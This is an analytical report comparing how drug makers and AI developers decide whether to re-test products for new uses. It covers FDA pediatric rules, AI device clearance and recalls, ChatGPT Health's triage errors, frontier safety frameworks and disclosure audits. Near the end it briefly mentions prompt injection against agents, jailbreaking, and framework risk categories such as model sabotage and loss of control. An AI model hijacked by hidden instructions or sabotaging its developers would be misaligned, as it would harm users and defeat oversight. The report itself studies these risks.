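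Eisenberg's other explanation is that a trial can end sales of a product that is selling well. Merck's painkiller Vioxx was bringing in $2.5bn a year when the company tested whether it could prevent colon polyps from coming back. Vioxx did reduce polyps in the trial, but it also raised the risk of serious heart problems, and Merck withdrew the drug in 2004. The company's market value fell by $26.8bn.

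In the previous section's formula, V stood for the extra revenue a developer could expect from publishing its results. Vioxx shows that V can be negative. This is especially likely when customers have already adopted the new use, since a good result will win few new customers and a bad one may drive many away. This was the case with hormone replacement therapy, which the FDA had approved for symptoms of menopause but doctors also prescribed widely to prevent heart disease, relying on studies that had observed patients without assigning treatments at random. The makers had little reason to test whether it worked for that purpose. The US National Institutes of Health eventually paid for a randomised trial of more than 16,000 women, which found that the therapy increased the risk of heart disease. The number of women taking one leading brand, Prempro, fell from 2.7 million to 1.5 million.

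Trazodone, an antidepressant from 1981 that doctors now prescribe mostly for insomnia, has both problems. *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending* (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025) estimates that at least 85% of US prescriptions for it in 2019 were off-label. Patients and insurers spent about $195m that year on trazodone for sleep problems, roughly ten times the $19m that a typical approval trial costs. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine advises against using it for insomnia, while two systematic reviews concluded that it is effective. A large trial could settle whether it works, but a maker that paid for one would risk losing its sales if the result was bad and would share the gains with other generic companies if it was good.

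Yet Merck ran the polyp trial even though no law required it. Eisenberg suggests several reasons. Vioxx was expensive, and without an approved label and a sales campaign, doctors might not have prescribed it to prevent a fairly unlikely condition. Pfizer had already started a similar trial of its rival drug Celebrex. Merck may also have hoped that long-term data would dispel some early worries about the heart. Its marketing executives reportedly opposed studying those worries directly, because doing so would suggest a lack of confidence in the drug. A trial of a new use could collect the same data while making Merck look confident. Merck's example suggests that companies will re-test voluntarily when approval would bring sales they can't get from unapproved use, and when a competitor may get there first.

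### Paying for children's studies, then requiring them

Doctors often give children drugs that makers have tested only on adults. Congress has tried both rewarding companies for testing drugs on children and requiring them to do it, and together the two policies come close to an experiment on which approach works better.

In 1997, Congress began offering six more months of protection from generics to makers that carry out the children's studies the FDA requests. The extension applies to every patent and exclusivity the maker still holds on the drug, so it covers sales to adults as well. This design deals with both of the problems Eisenberg describes, because generic companies can't undercut the reward and the maker gets it even if the drug turns out not to work in children.

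The policy is also expensive. If a drug sells $1bn a year, six months of protection covers about $500m of sales, far more than most trials cost. Patients and insurers bear the cost because they wait longer for cheap generics. The size of the reward depends on how well the drug sells to adults, which may have little to do with how badly children need the study, and a drug that has already lost its protection gets no reward. Sahragardjoonegani and colleagues report that the policy led to a large number of trials, many of which extended existing uses to children, and to a few entirely new uses. They describe the return to companies as highly lucrative. In October 2025, *US FDA Plan To Limit Studies Eligible For Pediatric Exclusivity Criticized* (Sutter, 2025) reported industry opposition to an FDA plan to restrict which studies qualify.

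In 2003, Congress passed the Pediatric Research Equity Act, which lets the FDA require makers of certain new drugs to study them in children, without any reward. This requirement is narrower than the reward scheme. According to FDA slides that compare the two, the agency can require studies only of uses it has already approved, and it must exempt most drugs for rare diseases. The requirement therefore covers a new group of patients but not a new purpose. An FDA speaker explained that under both laws, the label must describe the results even if they are negative or inconclusive.

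*Pediatric studies and labeling additions required by the U.S. FDA* (McGonigle, Naci and colleagues, 2025) tracked the pediatric studies the FDA required for new drugs approved from 2011 to 2023. Of the 222 studies due by the end of 2024, drug makers had finished 54 on time and 68 late, and 100 remained unfinished. Results had been added to the labels of 64 of the 117 drugs concerned.

Labels also took longer to change when a study's results were unfavorable. The change came an average of 5.7 years after the drug's original approval when a study led to approval for children, and 8.3 years when a study found the drug unsafe or ineffective in children. Makers may have been slower to finish or report studies that were going badly, but those studies may also have been harder to run. McGonigle and colleagues had no data on the reasons for delays.

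The FDA can do little about late studies in children. McGonigle and Bourgeois (2025), in *Delays in Pediatric Studies Required Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act*, found that 65 of 137 required studies had fallen behind. The agency sent formal letters about nine of them. Makers later completed two, and the other seven were still late, typically about four years after the letter. The FDA can fine companies that fail to complete required studies in adults, but the law forbids such fines for studies in children. The *Give Kids a Chance Act of 2025*, a bill in Congress, includes sections on getting these studies finished. According to *Give Kids a Chance*, a summary by the trade association MichBio, it would authorise enforcement against makers that miss their obligations through a lack of diligence.

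The duty produced evidence that might not otherwise exist, at no cost to the buyers of generics. But missing a deadline carried no penalty, and many companies missed theirs. Companies volunteered to do studies when they were paid, but the payments bore little relation to what the studies cost.

### Journal articles in place of trials

A drug maker that wants more off-label sales without running a trial can promote the unapproved use anyway. Warner-Lambert's drug gabapentin, sold as Neurontin, was approved for certain seizures and for nerve pain after shingles, but other uses made up as much as 95% of its sales. The company pleaded guilty to illegal promotion, and in 2004 Pfizer, which had bought it, settled the case for $430m. If doctors had prescribed the drug for those other uses without Warner-Lambert promoting them, the company could have kept the sales legally, still without testing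 the drug for those uses.

Companies can also legally influence doctors by giving them copies of journal articles. In the early 1990s, the FDA restricted this practice for articles about unapproved uses. The Washington Legal Foundation, a non-profit group with industry support, challenged the restrictions as a violation of free speech. The government argued that the restrictions gave companies a reason to test new uses properly and seek approval. In 1998, a federal court agreed that the government had a substantial interest in preserving this incentive, but ruled that the restrictions went too far because the FDA could instead have required companies to disclose that the use was unapproved. The agency then loosened its rules.

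Eisenberg expected this to weaken companies' incentive to run rigorous trials. A company could now pay for a small study and circulate the article, without paying for a trial large enough to satisfy the FDA or risking an unfavorable result from it. The articles it hands out may all be accurate, but the company chooses which ones to give doctors. It can also treat its unpublished trial data as a trade secret, a position the FDA has long supported.

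The FDA's January 2025 guidance still relies on disclosure. If a company shares scientifically sound studies of an unapproved use with doctors, the agency says it won't treat that alone as evidence that the company is marketing the use. In return, it expects the company to state that the use is unapproved and explain the studies' limits.

### How far the comparison carries over to AI

Generic competition is less of a threat to an AI developer that keeps its model on its own servers. A rival can't legally copy the model when a patent runs out, and the developer charges for every use, including new ones. If the developer's tests persuade more hospitals to use the model, it keeps much of the revenue. Competitors can still learn from a published study. A developer that lets anyone download its model is in a position closer to that of a drug maker facing generics.

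An AI developer can also see much more of how its product is used than a drug maker can. Drug makers and regulators have little information about off-label use. US safety surveillance didn't track it when Jung and colleagues were writing, although European makers had to report what they observed. Jung and colleagues trained software on 9.5 million clinical notes and identified 403 off-label uses that were missing from standard references. A developer that runs a chatbot receives users' questions directly. Privacy commitments may limit what it can examine, and it won't usually learn what happened to the patient. But it could notice thousands of people asking about insulin doses much sooner than a drug maker could notice a similar change in how its drug was used. This makes it harder for a developer to claim it didn't know about a new use.

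Another difference is that a trained professional has to approve each untested use of a drug, which is partly why US law tolerates such uses. Someone who asks a chatbot about their own medicine may have no such protection. That is a reason to expect more from AI developers than from drug makers, at least for products that the public uses directly.

Drugs also change much more slowly than AI models. The trazodone that pharmacists sell today is the same molecule that the FDA approved in 1981, so a trial would remain useful for decades. The required children's studies were planned to last 5.6 years on average. Few AI models stay on the market that long, so a developer has less reason to pay for a long study of one. But it can run many tests in days and repeat them on the next version. It may also be able to fix the problems it finds. Merck couldn't repair Vioxx, so the bad result ended the product,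 but a developer that discovers dangerous dosing advice can retrain the model or block the topic. AI developers therefore probably have less to fear from testing than drug makers do, except where they can't fix the fault.

### Whether AI needs its own FDA

Some people have proposed that AI developers should need approval before they release a product, as drug makers do. Eisenberg's account offers some support for this. She thinks the FDA's most effective way of getting companies to run trials is to demand them before a drug goes on sale, and that patents and exclusivity matter less. A company can't sell the drug until it has the evidence, so it can't profit from leaving a question unanswered.

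It is less clear what an AI regulator should approve. The AI Now Institute, a US research group, found that the FDA's approach fits AI applications better than it fits the base models underneath them. A tool for spotting strokes has a stated use, so a regulator can ask what evidence would show that it is safe and effective for that use. A general-purpose model has no single use to put on a label. A regulator could test it for some broad dangers, but approval for every purpose would mean very little, and approval for a short list of uses would make most of what people do with the model off-label.

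The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, has argued for FDA-style oversight of general-purpose models, also called foundation models. Overseeing the models themselves makes sense because a fault in one can spread to every product that uses it, and application builders often can't fix it. In Laufer and colleagues' economic model, developers also did less about safety when weak requirements applied only to application builders, which is a reason not to regulate only the final product. But approval would be hardest for small developers to afford, and it would delay useful products.

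These positions are compatible. A regulator could check foundation models for faults that would affect many products, and check each application for its stated use. Neither check would cover uses that people adopt after approval. The FDA has one of the strictest approval systems of any industry, yet about a quarter of US prescriptions are off-label, because the agency's power to demand evidence is greatest before the first sale. An AI regulator designed the same way would have the same weakness. To get new uses tested, it would also need a way to find out about them, and either the power to penalise companies that didn't study them or the money to fund the studies.

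## What the record of medical AI shows

The FDA requires less evidence for most medical devices, including most AI software that analyses scans, than for new drugs. The maker of a medium-risk device usually has to show only that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, known as the predicate. Kim found that 1,195 of 1,247 authorised AI devices (96%) reached the market by this route, called 510(k).

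Under FDA guidance from 2014, reviewers first check that the predicate is legally on sale and that the new device has the same intended use. If the uses differ, the new device can't take this route. The reviewers then compare the technology. If it differs, they ask whether the differences raise new questions about safety or effectiveness, and if not, whether the maker's data show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the device fails, its maker can apply for De Novo review, which is for new kinds of low- or medium-risk device, or for premarket approval, which is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

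A device cleared through 510(k) can become the predicate for a later one. Kim traces the chain of predicates for WRDensity, AI software that assesses breast density in scans, from its clearance in 2020 back to 1991, where the FDA's records of the chain end. Several of the earlier devices contained no AI. Each comparison in such a chain may be reasonable, but the last device can still have little in common with the first.

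Kim's deeper objection is that one machine learning model's resemblance to another is poor evidence that it will perform similarly, because the BERT retraining experiment showed that even near-identical models can perform very differently.

### Whether the route requires testing

Kim also writes that 510(k) has "no requirements for testing, clinical or otherwise", but the FDA's documents contradict this. According to the 2014 guidance, makers typically need performance data, and very few submissions rely on a description of the device alone. On its page about submission contents, the FDA calls a description of the tests and their results essential.

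The law requires testing for some kinds of device. The rule on stroke-triage software and similar products (reprinted by FindLaw) requires results showing that the software provides effective triage. The test must include enough cases from important patient groups and scanner types to measure performance in each. Another federal rule (in the eCFR) requires clinical testing of devices that measure iron in the liver.

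Kim's claim about clinical testing is better supported. In 2014 the FDA's main device office asked for clinical data in fewer than 10% of 510(k) submissions. In a draft, FDA's *Recommendations for the Use of Clinical Data in Premarket Notification [510(k)] Submissions* (2023), the agency still expected many devices to qualify on non-clinical data. The law also requires its reviewers to ask for the least burdensome evidence that will settle the question. Testing rules vary by category, and Kim finds no AI-specific requirements in the five largest categories of AI device, which account for nearly half of all authorised AI devices.

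The public record of what makers submitted is patchy. In *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025) reviewed the FDA's summaries for 691 AI devices authorised up to July 2023. Of these summaries, 323 gave no study design, and six of the other 368 reported a randomised trial. Among summaries that gave a sample size, the median was 300. The summaries omit parts of the full submissions, so some of the missing studies probably exist, but a hospital choosing between products can't read them.

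The typical maker of a medical AI device tests it before clearance, but mostly on a modest scale, and often publishes too little for others to judge the results.

### When a new use requires new evidence

The most important step for new uses is the comparison of intended uses. The FDA distinguishes a device's intended use (its general purpose) from its indications (the disease and patients it is for). A change in indications counts as a new intended use only if it raises a safety or effectiveness question that the predicate didn't raise, or could make a known concern significantly worse. Reviewers look most closely at certain changes, such as from diagnosis to screening, from adults to children, or from hospital to home.

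One of the FDA's examples is a surgical device cleared for destroying heart tissue. Its maker wanted to sell it as a treatment for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Reviewers already knew the device could destroy tissue, but they didn't know whether destroying it in the extensive pattern this treatment needs would correct the heartbeat, and whether it would damage the heart's electrical conduction. The agency treated this as a new intended use that called for a clinical outcome study and premarket approval.

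This line gives makers a reason to describe a new use modestly. A company may need only laboratory tests if the product's intended use is unchanged, but may need a trial if the intended use is new. The FDA reported that only about one in ten of its refusals under 510(k) were due to a new intended use. That could be because makers respect the line, because they word their applications to avoid crossing it, or because reviewers interpret it generously.

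The FDA also has some power over uses the maker doesn't state. If reviewers think people are reasonably likely to use a device for an unstated purpose, and that this could cause harm, they can clear the device with limitations. That can give doctors a warning, but it doesn't produce a study of the unstated use.

### How many devices have outcome studies

An AI device's accuracy on old scans doesn't show whether patients do better. In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) collected the trial registration numbers in the FDA's summaries of every AI device it had authorised by 5 December 2025, and searched for publications on patient outcomes.

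Researchers linked 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial. Twelve had posted results, and twelve had a peer-reviewed publication. For three devices, the trial's main outcome was something patients would notice, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. In 28 of the 34 trials, it was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Companies sponsored 32 of the trials, so nearly all of this evidence exists because a maker paid for it.

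The true number of studies is probably higher. The search could miss private studies, unregistered ones, and trials that the FDA's summaries don't mention, including some that began after clearance. Lin and colleagues also found three devices with patient outcomes, but they counted any outcome mentioned in an FDA summary, including vital signs, so their figure doesn't confirm the later one. An outcome trial also isn't the right test for every product. Software that measures organ volume, for example, might need only an accuracy study. Even so, the search would have to have missed a huge number of outcome studies for them to be common.

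Abulibdeh and colleagues blame incentives. AI health start-ups raise money in short cycles, and investors value FDA clearance more than evidence of benefit. Insurers then cover cleared devices whether or not anyone has shown that they help patients. A good outcome study therefore adds little revenue (V in the earlier formula), because clearance already lets the company sell the device. The company may also have replaced the software by the time the study ends.

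This account is plausible, but it is an interpretation. Abulibdeh and colleagues didn't compare companies with different investors, or devices that insurers treat differently. They also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage of trials could be a long-standing problem with all medical devices. The figures also suggest that clearance rules aren't the whole explanation. Only 3 of 1,059 radiology devices had a registered trial, compared with 12 of 126 heart devices, though the same regulator oversees both. The numbers are small, and the researchers didn't sort the devices by risk or route to market, but the gap is wide. Perhaps heart specialists ask for trials before they buy, or the heart devices are used for riskier tasks.

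### What recalls can reveal about missing tests

If makers skip useful tests, more of their products should have problems after launch. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 AI devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 devices. Of these recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate reported for 510(k) devices as a whole.

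Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds, although the estimate is imprecise (plausible range 2.4 to 14.6). These companies made 53% of the devices and accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may be pressing them to launch faster, but say the idea needs more study.

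There are other possible explanations. A large listed company sells more units, so more customers can notice a fault. It may also be more likely to build whole scanners, which can fail in many more ways. The recalls that Lin and colleagues list include one for lubricating grease that left marks on head scans and another for noise loud enough to damage hearing, and testing an algorithm would have caught neither. Lee and colleagues adjusted for a device's medical specialty and year of clearance, but not for whether it included hardware. However, 109 of their 182 recalls were for diagnostic or measurement errors, which better testing might well have caught.

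A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), does take hardware into account. It followed 903 devices, 43 of which were recalled. In the raw figures, makers again recalled a smaller share of devices with a reported clinical study (2.6%) than of those without one (7.8%). But they recalled 12.1% of products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1% of standalone software.

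Once Ren and colleagues considered these and other factors together, the link between recalls and missing clinical studies became much weaker, while the link with hardware remained strong. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a clinical study and 4.9% if it didn't, with ranges that overlap almost completely. Missing studies may still contribute to recalls, but the later analysis is weaker evidence for this than the 2025 odds ratio. Neither study can show that running a trial would have prevented a particular recall, since careful companies may both run more trials and build better products.

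Ren and colleagues also looked at the kinds of problem that users and makers had reported for each device. The most common was usage, reported for 12 of the 43 recalled devices, which means that people hadn't used the product in the way its maker expected. That category includes ordinary mistakes as well as off-label use, but it is where an untested new use would show up if anyone reported it.

### Performance in a new setting

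In the radiology review by Yu and colleagues that Kim cites, 70 of 86 systems did worse on outside data. The loss was 5% or less for about half of the systems and more than 20% for a few.

Those figures date from 2022 and describe older systems, so they are weak evidence of how much accuracy a current product would lose. Many of the losses were small and 16 systems had none, so the figures don't show that every move to a new hospital is dangerous. But a buyer can't tell in advance whether its system will lose much accuracy.

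Later research is clearer about how seldom outsiders can check accuracy than about how far it falls. Lin and colleagues found that 82% of FDA summaries didn't state the number of testing sites. Among those that did, the median was four. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules*, a review of AI that analyses plaque in the heart's arteries, also found that external validation was uncommon. In Lin and colleagues' data, 19% of devices cleared from 2021 onwards came with an assessment of bias between groups of patients, up from 2.5% of those cleared earlier, but the share reporting the results of a safety assessment fell from 37% to 13%.

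A bigger change of setting can make it unclear what counts as accurate. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that the cancer treatments recommended by IBM's Watson for Oncology matched doctors' decisions in only 33% of cases in Denmark and 12% of stomach cancer cases in China. The software wasn't necessarily wrong, because doctors in different countries follow different guidelines and have different drugs available. But a hospital couldn't assume the system's advice would suit local practice without trying it there.

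### Agreeing on tests in advance

AI software changes more often than most devices, and a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. In late 2022, Congress gave makers an alternative, the predetermined change control plan. In the plan, the maker describes the changes it expects to make, the test each change must pass, and the risks involved. If the FDA accepts the plan, the maker can release each of those changes once it passes its test, without applying again.

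Suppose the maker of a stroke-triage tool expects to retrain it for another manufacturer's scanners. Its plan might require the new version to reach a sensitivity of at least 70% on 300 scans from those machines. Only a version that passed could go to hospitals at once. Such a plan removes most of the regulatory delay from re-testing. It also sets the pass mark before anyone sees the result, so the company can't lower it later.

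These plans don't cover a new intended use. The changed device must still be substantially equivalent to its predicate, so it must keep the same general purpose. Turning the triage tool into a diagnostic one would therefore need its own application. The plans also cover only the maker's own changes. If doctors start to treat a notification as a diagnosis, the software hasn't changed, and nothing in the plan requires anyone to test it.

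### Chatbots that give health advice

Developers of general-purpose chatbots can avoid this system altogether. US law defines a device partly by what its maker intends it to do, and Kim, citing the legal scholar Sara Gerke, writes that intended use can free medical AI from device regulation entirely. A disclaimer that a chatbot doesn't provide medical advice is evidence of the developer's intent, though not conclusive, because the FDA can also consider advertising and other conduct. Adding a disclaimer costs almost nothing compared with a clinical study, which can cost millions.

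A chatbot's behavior may not match its disclaimer. In *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025) gave GPT-4 and Llama 3 clinical scenarios and instructed them to stay within the FDA's limits for decision-support software that isn't a device. Both models readily went beyond those limits, including in emergencies. A developer therefore can't rely on instructions alone to keep its model out of device-like uses.

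AI models now rarely include warnings in their answers to medical questions. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A longitudinal analysis of declining medical safety messaging in generative AI models*, put the same medical questions to models released over several years. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to under 1% in 2025. A developer can still disclaim medical use in its terms of service, which may help it legally, but few patients will read them. Without a warning in the answer, users lose one sign that nobody has cleared the product for medical use. The decline doesn't prove that harm has increased, since repeated warnings may do little good if people learn to ignore them.

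In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on decision-support software. By law, such software isn't a device if it meets four conditions: it doesn't analyse medical images or signals, it works with medical information, it supports the decisions of a health professional, and it lets that professional check the reasons for its recommendations. The agency used to treat software that gave a single recommendation as a device. It now says it won't enforce device rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The change spares some application builders a review that would have required evidence, but it doesn't cover chatbots that advise patients directly, because the exemption is for software that supports professionals. Those chatbots depend mainly on their stated purpose to stay outside device law.

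OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in the same month. Users can connect their medical records and fitness apps to it, and OpenAI states that it isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment. People had long asked ChatGPT about their health, but access to their records made ChatGPT Health a new use.

OpenAI did test for it, though it did not have to obtain FDA clearance. The company said that more than 260 doctors had worked with it over two years and had given feedback on its models' answers more than 600,000 times. It also used HealthBench, its own set of 5,000 health conversations, which scores answers against doctors' criteria. HealthBench tests, among other things, whether the model recognises that someone needs emergency care. This substantial voluntary work counts against the view that developers re-evaluate only when they are forced to. However, it did not examine what patients did after reading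 the answers.

Independent researchers soon reported a serious weakness in ChatGPT Health. For *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 medical cases and varied the details to obtain 960 responses. In 52% of the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It did well on textbook emergencies such as strokes and severe allergic reactions, but in some cases of a life-threatening complication of diabetes, it recommended seeing a doctor within a day or two.

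These were written cases, and a real patient might add details, ask again or go to hospital anyway. The result also applies to the product in early 2026, and OpenAI may have improved it since. But OpenAI had already tested how its models handle emergencies, so the weakness wasn't in an area it had overlooked. HealthBench combines many criteria into an overall score, and a model can score well while failing at the decision that matters most to a patient in danger. A device maker seeking clearance would have had to persuade a reviewer that it had measured the right thing, whereas OpenAI could choose its own test and decide what counted as a pass.

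## What developers of general-purpose models test and publish

Developers of general-purpose models can choose their own tests for most uses of their products, as OpenAI did for ChatGPT Health. The closest thing they have to a rule about re-testing is the safety framework each company writes for itself. A few laws now require the largest developers to publish a framework, but each company still decides most of its contents.

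### What triggers a new evaluation

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote their frameworks with catastrophes in mind. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tracks the dangers of cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses the same categories. The framework sets a High and a Critical level for each danger. OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At Critical, it also requires safeguards during development.

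The framework applies to new or updated products that could plausibly reach one of these levels in a way that existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release and any agent that is a big step up in capability. It also includes a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as a major new feature, if the change makes the earlier assessment out of date.

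The trigger for changed conditions comes closest to covering new uses, but it misses many of them. If a developer let its chatbot manage people's pension accounts, the chatbot would gain new access to tools, and its mistakes could ruin customers. But a bad investment doesn't help anyone build a weapon or attack a network, so the framework would require no new study unless the access also increased one of the three dangers.

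OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, describes how the company meets its legal duties in the European Union and California. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must make updates if a model's capabilities change materially or if new integrations raise risk. Connecting a chatbot to email or a bank is an integration, so this requirement could cover more new uses. But the risks are again severe ones, such as weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model.

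Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both moved away from numerical triggers for reassessing their models. Under the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic reassessed a model when its effective computing power (a measure that combines hardware with better methods) had grown fourfold or six months of improvements had accumulated. In February 2026, it replaced these triggers with regular risk reports. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to re-test a model after a sixfold increase in effective computing power or three months of further training. Since September 2025, its Frontier Safety Framework has called for an assessment when a model is first released, and again if a later version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better.

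| What changes | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (February 2026) | Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A more capable model | New evaluation for every frontier release | New analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those in the last risk report | New evaluation at first release, and after a material improvement |
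| Elapsed time | No trigger | Risk report every three to six months | No fixed interval |
| A new product or new tool access | Only if it could raise a tracked danger and makes the earlier assessment out of date | No separate trigger | Only if the model gains meaningful new capabilities |
| Main dangers covered | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement | Chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, sabotage by the model | Weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, loss of control |
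| Emotional support or legal advice | No trigger | No trigger | No trigger, unless manipulation reaches a severe scale |

An outsider could in principle check whether computing power has increased fourfold, while the company decides what counts as "meaningful" or "significant." But the looser wording can cover a small model with a dangerous new tool, which a fixed multiple can miss.

The capability triggers do lead to new ratings. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the commentator thezvi, discusses a November 2026 system card in which OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for self-improvement, the first of its publicly released models to reach that level. OpenAI also disclosed that two new models had become easier to jailbreak (to trick into ignoring their safeguards) and that it had changed what they refuse as a result.

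Emotional support and legal advice trigger nothing comparable. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, included persuasion, a category close to personal advice. *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, a news item from the time, describes it as covering outputs that affect users' beliefs. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in 2025 and now handles it through its usage rules. Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework that year, but only manipulation that could do severe harm at scale, which wouldn't include a chatbot talking one person out of seeing a doctor.

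This narrowness can reasonably be defended, because a framework for deciding whether a company may release a model at all needs a short list of dangers, and a developer can test for everyday harms separately. OpenAI does some of this separate testing. Its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a system card from October, includes HealthBench and a similar test for mental health, as well as conversations with simulated users in distress. The sections on safety, health and false statements don't name a test for legal advice, though a general test of false statements would catch some bad legal answers, and OpenAI may have run other tests that it didn't publish. Outside the framework, a developer tests a new use if someone at the company decides to.

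### What release reports leave out

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) is the largest audit of what developers publish about everyday harms. It covers 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, and 248 sources that appeared afterwards. Of the later sources, 211 came entirely from third parties and 17 entirely from developers. In the other 20, a developer tested both its own models and other companies'.

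They scored each report from 0 to 3 on seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups of people, environmental impact, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. On privacy, for example, a report with no mention of the subject would score 0, and one with only a statement such as "we check for leaks of personal data" would score 1. A report with a leak rate but no explanation of the test would score 2, and one with enough detail for a reader to understand the result would score 3.

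Developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The researchers found most third-party papers by searching for work on each subject, so they were largely scoring papers written about that subject, while a developer's report received a 0 for any subject it didn't cover. The comparison therefore shows that outsiders who study these subjects describe their tests well and that developers often say little about them. It doesn't show that the average model gets thorough outside testing on all seven subjects. Third-party work concentrates on popular models, mostly American ones.

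Outsiders can measure how a model treats different groups by sending it questions, but they can't discover how much electricity its training used or what its data labellers earned. Only about 8% of release reports mentioned data and moderation labour, and outsiders had published almost nothing on it.

Developers have reported less over time. The average score across all subjects fell from 1.25 for the four models in the sample from the third quarter of 2022 to 0.28 for the 22 models from the second quarter of 2025. Part of this decline could come from new companies that never reported much, but Reuel and colleagues also found declines at Meta, Google and Anthropic. Meta, for example, described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but mentioned them only vaguely for its most recent release.

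However, in the third quarter of 2025, the last in the data, the average rose to 0.66 and the score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09. This was a single quarter with eleven models, so the rise may not last. Environmental reporting didn't recover. Its score fell from 2.25 in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 three years later. Technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the drop, because developers had already shown that they could do this reporting.

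To learn why, the researchers interviewed ten people who worked for commercial and non-profit developers. One at a commercial developer said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us." Another thought companies left out environmental figures because they didn't want to look bad. The first interviewee said that bias got some attention, but that the political climate gave companies a reason to play it down. Sensitive content got the most attention, partly because business customers worry that an abusive chatbot would embarrass them.

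These answers fit the economic models well. Developers test and publish where a good result helps sales, and disclose little where a bad result could hurt them. But ten volunteers can't represent the industry, and some gaps have more innocent causes. Interviewees also complained that several of the subjects lack good tests and that new ones take a long time to design.

The audit is also limited to base models and the general chat versions that developers make from them, not finished applications. The researchers point out that an application needs tests designed for its setting and that the base model's developer often lacks the knowledge to design them. A low score therefore doesn't show that nobody tested a medical or legal product built on the model, but it does mean that the company building the product starts with less information. For example, if a firm wants to connect a model to its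 customers' email and the developer has published nothing about privacy, the firm has to start its privacy testing from scratch.

The audit also doesn't measure safety testing as a whole, because it leaves out weapons and cyberattacks, the frameworks' main subjects. Anthropic's average of 0.51, lower than OpenAI's 0.74 and Google's 1.30, therefore doesn't measure how carefully the company tests for biological risks. The researchers scored how much each report disclosed and did not judge the quality of the tests.

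### Tests of the agent and not only the model

An agent's safety depends on its permissions as well as its model. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents already on the market, including chat products with agent features, web browsers and business tools. Only four had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT agent, OpenAI's Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

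The researchers found no published results from the developer's own safety tests for 25 of the 30 products, and no third-party results for 23. Many of these products run on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. The model's system card, which a builder could cite, can't show whether a particular browser agent asks before it buys something, because that depends on the builder's instructions and controls. The index records public documents, so some builders may have run such tests and kept the results private, but customers choosing an agent can't see those results.

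All four agents with their own cards came from companies that also train the underlying models. These companies already have evaluation teams and a habit of publishing, so one more card probably takes little extra work. Application builders may have neither, so a missing card may not mean they are indifferent, but their customers still lack the information.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose about their models. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before, but the researchers had changed many of the questions, so the drop doesn't reflect developers' behaviour alone. Two of the areas where companies disclosed least were how people use their models after release and what effects those uses have. Without usage figures, an outside researcher can't tell whether a million people ask a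 model about evictions or only a few hundred, and has little basis for choosing which new use to study.

### Products that OpenAI tested again

OpenAI has published more re-tests of its existing technology than one might expect from the indices. In July 2025 it launched ChatGPT agent, which could browse websites, run code and act on a user's accounts. The system card covered risks that barely arise with a text-only chatbot. OpenAI tested whether instructions hidden in a web page could hijack the agent, an attack called prompt injection, and whether the agent asked for confirmation before taking steps with real consequences. As a precaution, OpenAI also treated the agent as High for biological and chemical risk, although it had no definite evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm.

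OpenAI now does this regularly. The tracking site ConductAtlas lists separate 2025 documents for versions of Codex, the company's coding agent, and Operator, its earlier browsing agent. Recent entries on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page include separate cards for image generation, cybersecurity and biology.

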